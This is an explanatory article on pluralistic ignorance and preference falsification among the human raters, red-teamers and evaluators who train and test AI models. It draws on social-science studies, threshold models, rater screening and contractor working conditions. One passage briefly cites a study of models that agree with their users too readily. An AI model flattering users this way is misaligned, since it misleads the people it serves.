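# Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification in human feedback and evaluator pools

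## What are pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a view or norm but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's private view because of perceived social pressure. Social scientists developed both ideas to explain how a group can keep supporting something that few of its members want. The ideas also apply to artificial intelligence, because AI companies train and test their systems using people's reported judgements.

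Companies pay raters to score a language model's answers, then use the scores in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a rater thinks an answer about mixing household chemicals is dangerous but marks it "harmless", expecting every other rater to do the same and not wanting to be the odd one out. Misreporting a private opinion in this way is preference falsification. The pool of raters is in a state of pluralistic ignorance if most of them think the answer is dangerous but each believes the others are sincere. But the other raters may really find the answer harmless, or they may know what their colleagues think and mark it "harmless" because a supervisor wants them to. The recorded ratings would look the same in all three cases.

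### Where the terms come from

The term "pluralistic ignorance" first appeared in 1931, in a book that Floyd Allport, a social psychologist at Syracuse University, wrote with his student Daniel Katz. Writers often credit the term to Allport's 1924 textbook, but Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, points out that the book used only the phrase "illusion of universality of opinions". Katz had found that most White fraternity members claimed no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them because they believed most other members objected. Miller stresses that pluralistic ignorance requires the members of a group to share the mistake, so one student misjudging the others is not enough.

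The economist Timur Kuran coined "preference falsification" in the 1980s. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference as the one the person conveys to others. People who falsify their preferences by conveying a different position from their private one gain rewards or escape punishments, but lose integrity. Kuran used this trade-off to build a threshold model of surprise revolutions. A rater who clicks at random to finish early gives a worthless rating but isn't falsifying a preference, because the rater isn't responding to social pressure.

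Scholars disagree on whether pluralistic ignorance has to include a false public act. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* starts from a strict definition that Bjerring and colleagues proposed in 2014. Under this definition, all members of a group believe some proposition, believe that everyone else believes the opposite, act as if they believed the opposite themselves, and treat the others' behaviour as strong evidence of what the others think. The paper adds the condition that they act this way because they fear social consequences. That definition rules out pluralistic ignorance among people who speak their minds. Miller's looser definition requires only that group members systematically misestimate one another's attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. It suits the study of ratings better because it separates a mistaken belief from a false statement, and one can occur without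 the other.

*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's actions, private attitudes and beliefs about others all change over time. In the model, pluralistic ignorance can appear even when nobody stays silent or deceives others, because people revise their beliefs about others more slowly than they change their own minds. A pool of raters in this state could still produce honest data, with each rater marking the dangerous answer "harmful" while supposing that most colleagues would disagree.

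The best illustration of preference falsification without the mistaken belief is a laboratory game in Duffy and Lafky's *Living a Lie* (2018). Students in groups of twelve were each given a private type, X or Y, and publicly chose X or Y in each of 20 rounds. A choice paid more the more players made it, and more again if it matched the player's own type. Everyone began as an X. In one version, exactly one player turned into a Y each round, and the instructions told everybody so, so from round 13 any player could work out that all twelve were now Ys. Of the six groups given a strong incentive to conform, one kept choosing X almost without exception to the end, and did so again when the game restarted. The payoffs explain this, because switching to Y alone would have cut a player's payoff for the round from $6.43 to 75 cents, although all twelve would have earned $9.00 each if they had switched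 together.

Duffy and Lafky call this outcome an extreme case of pluralistic ignorance, but the label fits badly because the players had enough information to work out each other's preferences. What they lacked was others who would switch with them. One group in six is weak evidence of how often this happens outside a laboratory, but it does show that people can keep misrepresenting their preferences even when they could easily find out what the others prefer.

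### Neighbouring ideas

Several other concepts describe a mismatch between what people think, what they say and what they suppose about others.

| Concept | Private view | Public statement | Belief about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most reject the view | Often goes along with it | Wrong: most others accept it |
| Preference falsification | Differs from the statement | False, because of social pressure | Right or wrong |
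| Conformity | May or may not change | Moves towards the group's | Right or wrong |
| False-consensus effect | Any | Any | Others are more like me than they are |
| Spiral of silence | Seems to be a minority view | Little or nothing | Right or wrong: I am in the minority |
| Non-attitude | None that is settled | Whatever the question calls for | Any |

Conformity is the broadest of these terms. It covers both a rater who is honestly persuaded by colleagues' scores and one who matches them without being persuaded, though only the second has falsified a preference. A conforming rating therefore doesn't show whether the rater's mind changed. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), a study of AI agents in simulated groups, uses a narrower sense, contrasting pluralistic ignorance with conformity that involves genuinely adopting the group's belief.

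The false-consensus effect is people's tendency to assume that others resemble them more than they do. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes it as the mirror image of pluralistic ignorance, though the two can coexist around the same norm. This is possible because Miller defines false consensus as a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others, and pluralistic ignorance as a gap between the average guess and the truth. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters privately think an answer is harmful. Those 70 guess, on average, that 18 raters in the pool think so, and the other 30 guess 8. There is false consensus because the raters who think the answer is harmful guess higher than the rest, and pluralistic ignorance because the average guess across the pool is 15 when the true figure is 70.

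In the spiral of silence, which Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described in 1974, people who think they hold a minority view go quiet for fear of isolation, while those who think they are in the majority become more willing to speak. This can silence a real minority that has misjudged nothing, but it can also produce pluralistic ignorance. In Miller's account, people mistake a loud minority for the majority, and the actual majority conforms to it. Meeting more people then no longer corrects the mistake, because the people one meets are now acting like the minority.

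A person with a non-attitude, meaning no stable opinion on a question, has no dissent to hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers on several political issues correlated poorly from one time to another. Many of them seem to have had non-attitudes and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters may do the same, and *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences.

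### How human judgement enters AI development

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. RLHF comes next, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe it in three stages. First, raters compare pairs of answers to the same request and indicate which they prefer, or sometimes score a single answer. Second, another model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Third, the developers adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The reward model stands in for the raters because training produces far more answers than people could read. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), developers typically fit it to the pooled judgements of all raters, and it reduces each answer to a single number.

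Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions in this arrangement: that each rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Non-attitudes violate the first assumption. Preference falsification violates the second, since the rater with the household chemicals had a clear view that never reached the data. Hiring more raters would not obviously help, because pooling cancels errors that point in different directions and social pressure tends to push everyone the same way.

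Other people judge the model later. Red-teamers try to make it misbehave, such as by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions, so that the developer can find and fix the fault. Evaluators inside or outside the company test what the model can do and how it behaves, and write up the results. Other AI models may also act as judges at this stage or stand in for raters during training. Finally, the company's staff, including researchers, safety specialists and executives, weigh the findings and decide whether to release the model. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose own data come from ratings, say their concern about validity also applies to red-teaming and model evaluation.

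People in each job would withhold dissent in different ways. A red-teamer might leave out a fault that colleagues seem to find trivial, an evaluator might soften a verdict, and an engineer might stay silent in a release meeting. They also differ greatly in how much they see of one another. A rater working alone at home has to guess colleagues' views from instructions and feedback, while staff in a meeting can watch each other's faces. Miller argues that pluralistic ignorance can arise in both conditions. When people see only a few of their peers, those few may be unrepresentative. When people meet face to face, they all act calm and assume that everyone else's calm is sincere.

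### Three measurements

A researcher can't tell from existing ratings whether raters agree or are hiding dissent. Testing for pluralistic ignorance therefore requires three measurements from the same group: what members privately think, what they publicly say, and what they estimate the others privately think (their second-order belief). Here are invented figures for a pool of 100 raters, 90 of whom marked an answer "harmless".

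| State of the pool | Privately think the answer harmful | Mark it "harmful" | Average estimate of the share who privately think it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance, with falsification | 70% | 10% | 15% |
| Fear, with accurate beliefs | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Real agreement | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Leaving out any column loses information. A researcher with only the private and public figures would find that 60 of 100 raters are hiding a view, but could not tell whether they do so out of ignorance or fear. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, make this objection to earlier computer models, which counted everyone whose inner and outer states differed without considering what the group took its norm to be. Psychologists more often omit the public statement. Simply Psychology describes the usual method as asking respondents about their own attitude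 and about the average member's. This can reveal a misperception, but not whether it changed what anyone said.

Ignorance and fear need different remedies. If evaluators go along with the apparent majority because they don't know that 70 per cent of the pool thinks the answer harmful, telling them removes their reason for doing so. Evaluators who already know the figure but are afraid to dissent need protection from whoever would punish them or, like the stuck group in Duffy and Lafky's game, a way to coordinate a change.

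For the test to work, raters must estimate what other raters *think*, not how they will *mark* the answer. If members of the frightened pool are asked how many colleagues will mark the answer "harmful", they will correctly say about 10 per cent. An analyst who compared that figure with the 70 per cent who privately think the answer is harmful would wrongly diagnose a misperception. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people's judgements of model outputs vary with the instructions, fatigue and the design of the interface, so the private and public questions should also match in everything except privacy.

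No one can observe a private view directly. As the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago explains, studies of this sort treat the opinion that the relevant population reports as the "truth". If raters doubt that the private survey is private, they will falsify their views there too, and a pool affected by fear or pluralistic ignorance will appear to be in real agreement.

Estimates of other people's views are even harder to interpret. In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, Carlson and Hill warn that common instruments do not separate uncertainty from error. For example, a rater who answers "50 per cent" may simply have no idea. They address this by asking for beliefs as probabilities and paying small sums for accuracy. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* argues that pluralistic ignorance requires people to believe that others disagree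 with them, not just to be unsure what others think.

People also misjudge proportions in general. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) trace one such error to ordinary habits of thought in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) describes the wider pattern, in which people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. This pattern alone might explain an average guess of 58 per cent when the true figure is 70, but a guess of 15 would be much harder to explain this way.

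The three numbers also don't measure whether the private views are settled. Raters with no real opinion will still fill in a private survey, and their answers could fall anywhere in the first column. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving the same rater the same item again in a later session. If the answers vary widely though the item hasn't changed, the rater probably had no hidden view.

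## How can a group keep saying what most members do not believe?

A group can defend a view that few of its members hold, even if nobody planned for this to happen. Suppose nine evaluators at an AI company are discussing a draft report in which their manager calls a new model safe to release. All nine privately think the draft is wrong. One is leaving the company next week, and the other eight want to keep their jobs.

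### How silence spreads

Objecting would at least create an awkward moment and displease a manager, so each evaluator waits for someone else to object first. When nobody does, each evaluator has to interpret the silence of eight colleagues, and the obvious reading is that they are happy with the draft.

In Lütz and Wardil's computer model, everyone in a newly formed group starts by doing nothing, and the members take this to be the group's norm. Their example is a difficult lecture after which no one asks a question. Each confused student stays silent but assumes the others are silent because they understood the lecture.

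This mistake makes speaking up seem riskier. An evaluator who would object if she thought the group was divided stays silent because she doesn't want to be the only objector. Her silence then gives the other eight another reason to think that everyone agrees.

People who copy each other because they are unsure can produce the same outward agreement. Economists call this herd behaviour, and Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, distinguish it from pluralistic ignorance by its motive. People in a herd want to be right and assume that the others know more, whereas people in pluralistic ignorance already have a view and hide it to gain approval. Better evidence about the model would therefore change the judgments of herding evaluators, but those in pluralistic ignorance need better evidence about one another's views.

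Willer and colleagues argue that both states are fragile. In Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", one child laughs and the pretence collapses. To explain why pretence in real groups often doesn't collapse so easily, we need to know what a person weighs before speaking and why people who doubt a norm might punish others for breaking it.

### Kuran's model and the threshold example

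Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, summarises the three things that people weigh in Kuran's theory when they decide what position to declare. Intrinsic utility is the value of the outcome itself. Reputational utility comes from how others respond to the declared position. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of declaring one's real position. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone might privately prefer 30 but earn the most approval by declaring 70. They may declare 30, 70 or something in between, depending on how much each kind of utility matters to them.

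In his 1989 paper, Kuran reduces this to two terms:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the private preference, y is the public one, R is the reputational payoff, and N is the payoff from integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. Kuran leaves out the value of the outcome because he assumes that people take the outcome as given, since one citizen among millions has almost no influence on it. A strong wish for change still makes lying more unpleasant, but it doesn't give people a reason to think their own protest will bring the change about.

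Rasmusen objects that people in smaller groups know a single speech or vote may well decide the outcome. Kuran's simplification therefore suits a pool of thousands of raters better than a meeting of nine evaluators, where one objection might delay a release.

Invented numbers can illustrate this kind of weighing among the nine. An evaluator who stays quiet gets one point of goodwill for each of the eight colleagues who is also quiet. An evaluator who objects gets one point for each colleague who has already objected, loses four for annoying the manager, and gains some for being honest. Suppose one evaluator gains 11 points for honesty. If nobody has objected yet, she gets 8 points for staying quiet and 7 for objecting, so she stays quiet. Once one colleague has objected, she gets 7 for staying quiet and 8 for objecting, so she objects.

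Her threshold is the number of people who must speak before she will, which here is 1. If the other seven who are staying value honesty at 9, 9, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points, the same calculation gives them thresholds of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Now the departing colleague, who no longer cares what the manager thinks, objects.

| People who have spoken | Thresholds this satisfies | New total |
|---|---|---|
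| 1 (the departing colleague) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 5, 6 | 9 |

All eight follow. But if honesty were worth 10 points instead of 11 to the first evaluator, she would get 7 points whether she spoke or stayed silent after the departing colleague's objection. She would then have no reason to speak, and her threshold would be 2. Nobody else has a threshold below 2, so the departing colleague would be the only person to object.

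Before anyone speaks, all nine members of each group privately reject the draft, so a perfectly honest survey would find no difference between the groups. Their average thresholds are also almost equal, at 3.25 and about 3.4. Not every threshold matters this much. If one of the 2s in the original group were raised to 3, everyone would still speak in the end. If two people had been leaving the second group instead of one, all the others would have followed them in speaking.

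Kuran finds the same sensitivity in a whole society. In one of his cases, a fifth of the population wants change as strongly as the model allows, yet nobody says so in public. If people came to expect that more than 15 per cent would openly side with the opposition, everyone would eventually do so. News that many others are hiding their views could produce that expectation. But such news has this effect only if it changes what people expect others to *say*, which is why the group in Duffy and Lafky's game stayed stuck even though its members knew everyone's preferences.

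The revolutions that Kuran studied surprised even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found the country stable. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini was still telling close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran's *Now out of Never* applies the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Sunstein (2019), in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade*, adds that even an observer who knew everyone's preferences and thresholds could not foresee who would hear whom at the right moment.

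This makes the theory hard to test. If a group stays quiet, its members may be content, or they may privately disagree but have slightly higher thresholds for speaking out. If they do start to dissent openly, an analyst can always choose thresholds afterwards that fit. The example shows that a small push can bring hidden dissent into the open, but not how many silent groups are in that position.

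A preference cascade, in which one person after another voices a hidden view, isn't always welcome. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) ran experiments around the 2016 US presidential election and found that Donald Trump's rise in popularity made people more willing to express anti-immigrant views in public. Learning what others think can lead people to voice any view they had kept to themselves, whatever its merits.

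### Why doubters punish dissent

Fear explains why people comply with a norm they dislike, but it is harder to see why they would press others to comply. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggest in *The Emperor's Dilemma* that they do it to look sincere. People tend to overestimate how easily others can read their thoughts, so an evaluator who praises the draft without believing in it may worry that her colleagues can tell. Criticising someone who objects is an easy way to seem sincere. Centola and colleagues call this false enforcement, and it means the pressure to conform can come from people who would all be glad to see the norm disappear.

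A simulation tested the idea with 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few true believers always follow the norm, and they press their neighbours to follow it when too many don't. The doubters start out breaking the norm. Each doubter takes the number of neighbours pressing for the norm, subtracts the number pressing against it, and divides by eight. If the result is greater than the strength of the doubter's conviction, which ranges from just above 0 to 0.38, the doubter complies. If it exceeds that conviction by more than 0.125, the assumed burden of enforcement, the doubter starts pressing others too.

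If three of a doubter's eight neighbours are true believers, the pressure on the doubter is 3/8, or 0.375. That is enough to turn any doubter with a conviction below 0.25 into an enforcer, and about two thirds of doubters have a conviction that low. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on the next ring of neighbours, and eventually the doubters do enough of the enforcing that the true believers can stop.

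Five believers placed close together could set off a cascade through the other 995 agents in this way, but five scattered at random could not. When every agent could see every other, a cascade required about a third of the population to be believers. Replacing more than a tenth of the ties between neighbours with ties to random agents prevented cascades. Centola and colleagues conclude that unpopular norms depend on people seeing an unrepresentative sample of the group.

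Full visibility prevented a cascade from starting, but it would not have stopped one already under way. If everyone in a fully connected population is already enforcing the norm, no agent gains by stopping alone, even if none of them believes in it. An evaluator who could watch everyone in the company would see all of them enforcing the norm.

The agents count how many neighbours are pressing for and against the norm, and never estimate what anyone privately thinks. Strictly, this is a model of preference falsification under real pressure, and Centola and colleagues add pluralistic ignorance when they interpret it. The agents also can't confide in each other, which is an important difference from people. Centola and colleagues cite James Kitts's study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, which found that local ties made residents' picture of the norm *more* accurate because residents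 admitted to their friends that they had broken the rules.

Willer and colleagues looked for false enforcement in people. They gave 52 students three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B came from the same bottle, and cup C contained added vinegar. Before rating the wines, each student saw ratings that appeared to come from four other tasters but were generated by a computer. These simulated tasters praised A and ranked B below even the vinegary C. A fifth, who rated after the student, gave A and B the same grade. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters, half of them publicly and half privately.

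Of the 51 students whose data were kept, 27 rated B below the identical A. These students graded the lone dissenter below the tasters who had gone along with the group when their grades were public, but above them when their grades were private. Some of the 27 probably weren't conforming, since another 11 students rated B above A without any pressure to do so. But imagined differences in taste can't explain why the students' grades for fellow tasters depended on whether those grades were public.

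In a second experiment, students graded a deliberately meaningless academic text that the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Those who judged it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A counts as 4, while those who had first seen four favourable judgements gave it 2.73. As in the first experiment, students who had praised the text favoured fellow conformists over the dissenter more strongly in public than in private. The samples were small (52 and 76 students), but the same pattern appeared in two quite different tasks.

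The effect has limits. In a pilot, 18 students disagreed when the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine. Willer and colleagues suggest that false enforcement may need some private uncertainty unless the pressure is severe. If so, evaluators would be more likely to police one another over a borderline answer than over an obviously dangerous one.

False enforcement also has to fool its audience, and in a third experiment people did take enforcement as a sign of real conviction. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that, if this argument is right, enforcers will look more sincere than bystanders, and a norm will have enforcers as long as the group has insecure members. An audience that knew some people enforce norms they don't believe in might be harder to fool.

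### Asch and the effect of a single ally

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the best-known evidence that people will deny what they can plainly see. Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The other people in the room were actors, and in certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Willer and colleagues report that participants gave the wrong answer in 32 per cent of those rounds, and that 74 per cent did so at least once. People who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes. The 32 per cent is a share of answers, although Rasmusen reports it as a share of people.

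Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that when one other person in the room gave the correct answer, participants erred only about a quarter as often. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the lone dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, so breaking the unanimity was enough to help. This fits the threshold model, in which many people are waiting for just one other person to speak.

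Asch's participants had nothing at stake, and they might have conformed less if they had been paid for correct answers. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants and five actors per group. The error rate was 33 per cent without payment and 25 per cent when correct answers earned money, so payment reduced conformity but left most of it in place. Participants also moved towards the group on political statements, with a conformity rate of 38 per cent.

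Asch's finding has held up for 70 years, even when participants were offered a modest financial incentive. It shows that people falsify their answers when they face a unanimous majority. It doesn't demonstrate pluralistic ignorance, because the actors who made up the majority knew the truth and only one person in the room could be mistaken about the others. It also doesn't show that ordinary groups reach false unanimity without a researcher arranging it.

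### Drinking at Princeton

Prentice and Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, studied a norm that already existed among students. They asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student felt, both on a scale from 1 to 11. The students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average student's at 7.0. If both sets of answers were honest, the students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with drinking.

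The general tendency for guesses to drift towards the middle of a scale can't explain the Princeton result. The middle of this scale was 6, so that tendency would have led students to place the average student between 5.3 and 6, but they placed the average student above 6.

A stronger objection is that students may have played down their own comfort with drinking because they were answering a psychologist, or because people like to think they are more sensible than average. The phrase "the average student" may also bring to mind the loudest people at a party. Survey answers can shift a great deal for such reasons. Rasmusen cites an example from Kuran's book in which 46 per cent of white Americans described black people as "irresponsible" when an earlier question had mentioned affirmative action, but only 23 per cent did when the order was reversed. The direction of the Princeton gap is credible,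 but its exact size depends on the wording.

Better evidence comes from telling people about the error and seeing what they do. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, assigned first-year students to a discussion of either pluralistic ignorance about drinking or how an individual makes decisions when offered a drink. Four to six months later, the students in the first group reported drinking less. These are again self-reports, and students who have heard that heavy drinking is unpopular have a new reason to understate their own.

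### Saudi men and women's work

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, avoided much of this problem by giving people a choice with consequences. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives took a job. The men met in sessions of about 30 from the same area. Each man said privately whether women should be free to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the session agreed, and accurate guesses earned a reward. About 87 per cent agreed, and roughly three quarters underestimated the support in their session.

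The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. At the end, every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. For interviews, the figures were 6 per cent and about 1 per cent. The increase in employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

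The drift towards the middle is a more serious problem here than at Princeton. When the true share is 87 per cent, almost any error or cautious guess will be an underestimate, so some of the measured gap may reflect only uncertainty. But hearing the true figure changed the men's choices, which should not have happened if they had already known it and only reported it badly. The experiment therefore shows that the men lacked accurate information about one another and that this affected their choices, though it doesn't show that each man was confidently wrong.

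It also doesn't show that every man who guessed too low was a case of pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. A man who thinks 60 per cent of his neighbours approve has badly underestimated their support, but he doesn't believe he is in a minority. He may still hold back if he fears the other 40 per cent.

*Misperceptions About Others* (2022), Bursztyn and Yang's review of 79 studies on many subjects, finds that such misperceptions are widespread. The errors usually lean in one direction instead of scattering around the truth, and Bursztyn and Yang argue that measurement error alone can't account for them. The lean isn't decisive evidence, because guesses that drift towards the middle also err in one direction whenever the true share is far from half. The more convincing evidence is that correcting people's beliefs often changes what they do.

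Bursztyn and Yang also report that people misjudge members of their own group much less than they misjudge outsiders. Evaluators who work together should therefore know each other's views better than strangers would, so a national survey may overstate how much they misjudge one another. The finding that best applies to evaluators is that people in real groups can misread one another badly enough to change their behaviour. Only measurements of evaluators can show how often they do so.

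### When people come to believe what they say

People who hide a view may eventually give it up. Prentice and Miller followed students through a term and found that the men's attitudes to drinking moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. If the men had moved all the way, a survey at the end of the year would have found no dissent and no gap between their attitudes and the norm they perceived, even though their agreement began with a mistake about what others believed.

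Models differ on what happens next. In Lütz and Wardil's model, people who copy others often enough eventually adopt the view they copied. Once people imitate in about 80 per cent of their decisions, almost nobody gets the chance to express a dissenting view, and private dissent dies out, leaving the group in real agreement on silence. Centola and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they let their false enforcers become believers. The converts no longer had anything to prove, so they stopped pressing the remaining doubters. In the run Centola and colleagues describe, two thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply.

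The results conflict because the models assume different sources of pressure. Centola and colleagues assume that insecure people produce it, so sincerity removes it, while Lütz and Wardil's agents copy what they see. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (Dehghani Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues, 2022) lets actions and opinions influence each other, and its simulations reproduce the broad pattern of the Princeton findings. Different models can each produce a plausible gap between private and public views, so a good match with observed behavior doesn't show which one describes people.

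People sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Rasmusen notes that a person may learn from others' opinions, as when diners let the one person who knows Korean food order for the table. An evaluator may drop an objection because a colleague's argument persuaded them, or only because they got used to the official line after months of repeating it. Either way, they would now give the same answer in a private survey, so to tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to have recorded each evaluator's judgement before the group discussed the model.

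## Do paid raters and red-teamers hide their disagreement?

Unlike the evaluators discussing a safety report, who could all hear that nobody had objected, most paid raters work alone and never see one another's answers. A rater at home sees a request, a pair of answers and a form. No unanimous group answers first, as happened in Asch's experiments, and no colleague can punish the rater for dissenting. Researchers often keep raters apart on purpose. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate mobile phones, two experts labelled each agent's behaviour without seeing the other's labels, the model's name or any automated score.

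Raters also disagree openly. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a project on how safety systems should respond to images and text, two annotators chose different initial labels for 4,032 of 27,819 items (about 14 per cent). *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an agreement rate of only 63 per cent for Anthropic's annotators. Raters under overwhelming pressure to agree would not produce figures like these. But the figures include only the disagreement that raters recorded. Two raters who both label a dangerous answer "harmless" count as agreeing, even if neither believes it is harmless.

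Some raters do learn what others think. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that agree with their users too readily, annotators labelled answers alone and then discussed the cases on which they differed. They could keep their own judgement, but those who changed a label may have been persuaded or may just have wanted to end the discussion. The study calculated agreement from the labels after discussion, which can't distinguish between the two. Comparing these with the first-round labels would at least show how many annotators changed their labels and whether they moved towards the majority.

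### How a lone rater can still conform

A rater who never meets a colleague can still work out which answer the client expects. The rater can read the client's view in the guidelines and see how the client applies it from test questions with known answers. If the client rejects some of the rater's work, the rater also learns which judgements to avoid.

Agreement screening means hiring, keeping or paying raters according to how well they match a reference answer or one another. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a language model it trained with RLHF in 2022. OpenAI compared applicants' rankings of model outputs with its own researchers' rankings, and used 75 per cent agreement as a soft cutoff. It also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive requests. Raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat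 room.

Suppose such a test has 20 questions. An applicant who disagrees with the researchers on six of them and answers honestly scores 70 per cent and risks rejection. If she correctly guesses the researchers' answer to one of the six and gives that instead, she scores 75 per cent. That one falsified answer could be enough to get her the job, and she would learn that raters are rewarded for agreeing with the researchers.

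Screening can also remove dissent without anyone lying. If a company rejects applicants who honestly say they disagree with the researchers, the raters it hires may sincerely share the researchers' views. A private survey of those raters would find no hidden dissent, because the dissenters never joined the pool. The raters' agreement would be a poor guide to what people outside the pool think. Who joins can affect the results. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, cites a study in which changing the mix of people whose judgements counted altered 14 per cent of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

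Clients can also score raters against one another. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) uses CrowdTruth, a published method that gives each rater a quality score reflecting their overall agreement with other raters. A score like this rewards guessing what the others will mark. Suppose a rater thinks an answer is harmful but expects eight in ten raters to mark it "harmless". The rater would expect to match a randomly chosen colleague 80 per cent of the time by marking it "harmless", but only 20 per cent of the time by answering honestly. If every rater reasons this way, they will all mark the answer "harmless" and see their expectation confirmed, even if most of them privately think it harmful.

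Pluralistic ignorance could arise this way among people who have never seen each other's work. Raters would have to know about the score, care about it and make the same wrong guess about their colleagues, and nobody has shown that all three conditions hold in a commercial pool. A rater can also copy the client's reference answer while knowing that most other raters dislike it too, which is preference falsification without pluralistic ignorance.

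### What developers disclose

Developers have differed in whether they screen raters for agreement. According to Coyne, Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a small number for very poor work. Anthropic's low agreement rate may partly reflect this approach. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a project by Menick and colleagues that used a "super group" of raters who had shown high agreement with experts.

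*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build language models, found that Meta tested the people who wrote example answers for its 2023 model Llama 2 on their "alignment with our sensitive topics guidelines", among other things. Meta didn't say whether it also tested the people who compared answers, and the survey found no information about such tests in Meta's later publications. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. It adds that industry secrecy makes it impossible to check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received.

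Published research projects give a partial view of current practice. *Guarding with Judgment* sent 4,964 items to adjudication, including 932 on which both annotators agreed but an AI model's assessment differed. Raters in such a project may have a reason to agree with the model as well as with each other. Munir and colleagues find that people increasingly check labels suggested by a model, and that they are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. This would hide some disagreement even if raters had no fear of dissenting and no beliefs about other raters' views.

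### Pay and insecure work

Munir and colleagues come closest to describing preference falsification among data workers. They use the term "performative alignment" when workers in poorer countries, afraid of not being paid, suppress their own cultural knowledge and guess "what the requester wants". Workers also have a financial reason to give quick, generic answers. The review draws these conclusions from interviews and other studies across many kinds of labelling. It makes falsification in RLHF plausible, but it doesn't measure it there or estimate how many answers these pressures change.

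Reports about working conditions illustrate the threat. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed about 1,400 raters for Google, that one of them spent a year classified as temporary, and that the company laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises accounts from people who trained AI systems through Uber. Some said they had weeks with no hours, and one reported being dismissed by email, without a reason, about a week after starting.

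Speaking up about such conditions may also be risky. A task lead among the Google raters alleged in Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic had deleted posts about working conditions from internal channels and held a meeting to discourage more. Business Standard (2025) reported that at least two workers had filed retaliation complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for employment conditions, and that Google audited its suppliers. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a 2024 investigation that found a platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

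These disputes concern pay, hours and organising, and don't establish that anyone lost work over an honest rating. They are indirectly relevant because a contractor who loses a project without explanation can't rule out that unusual ratings were the cause, and may rate more cautiously on the next one.

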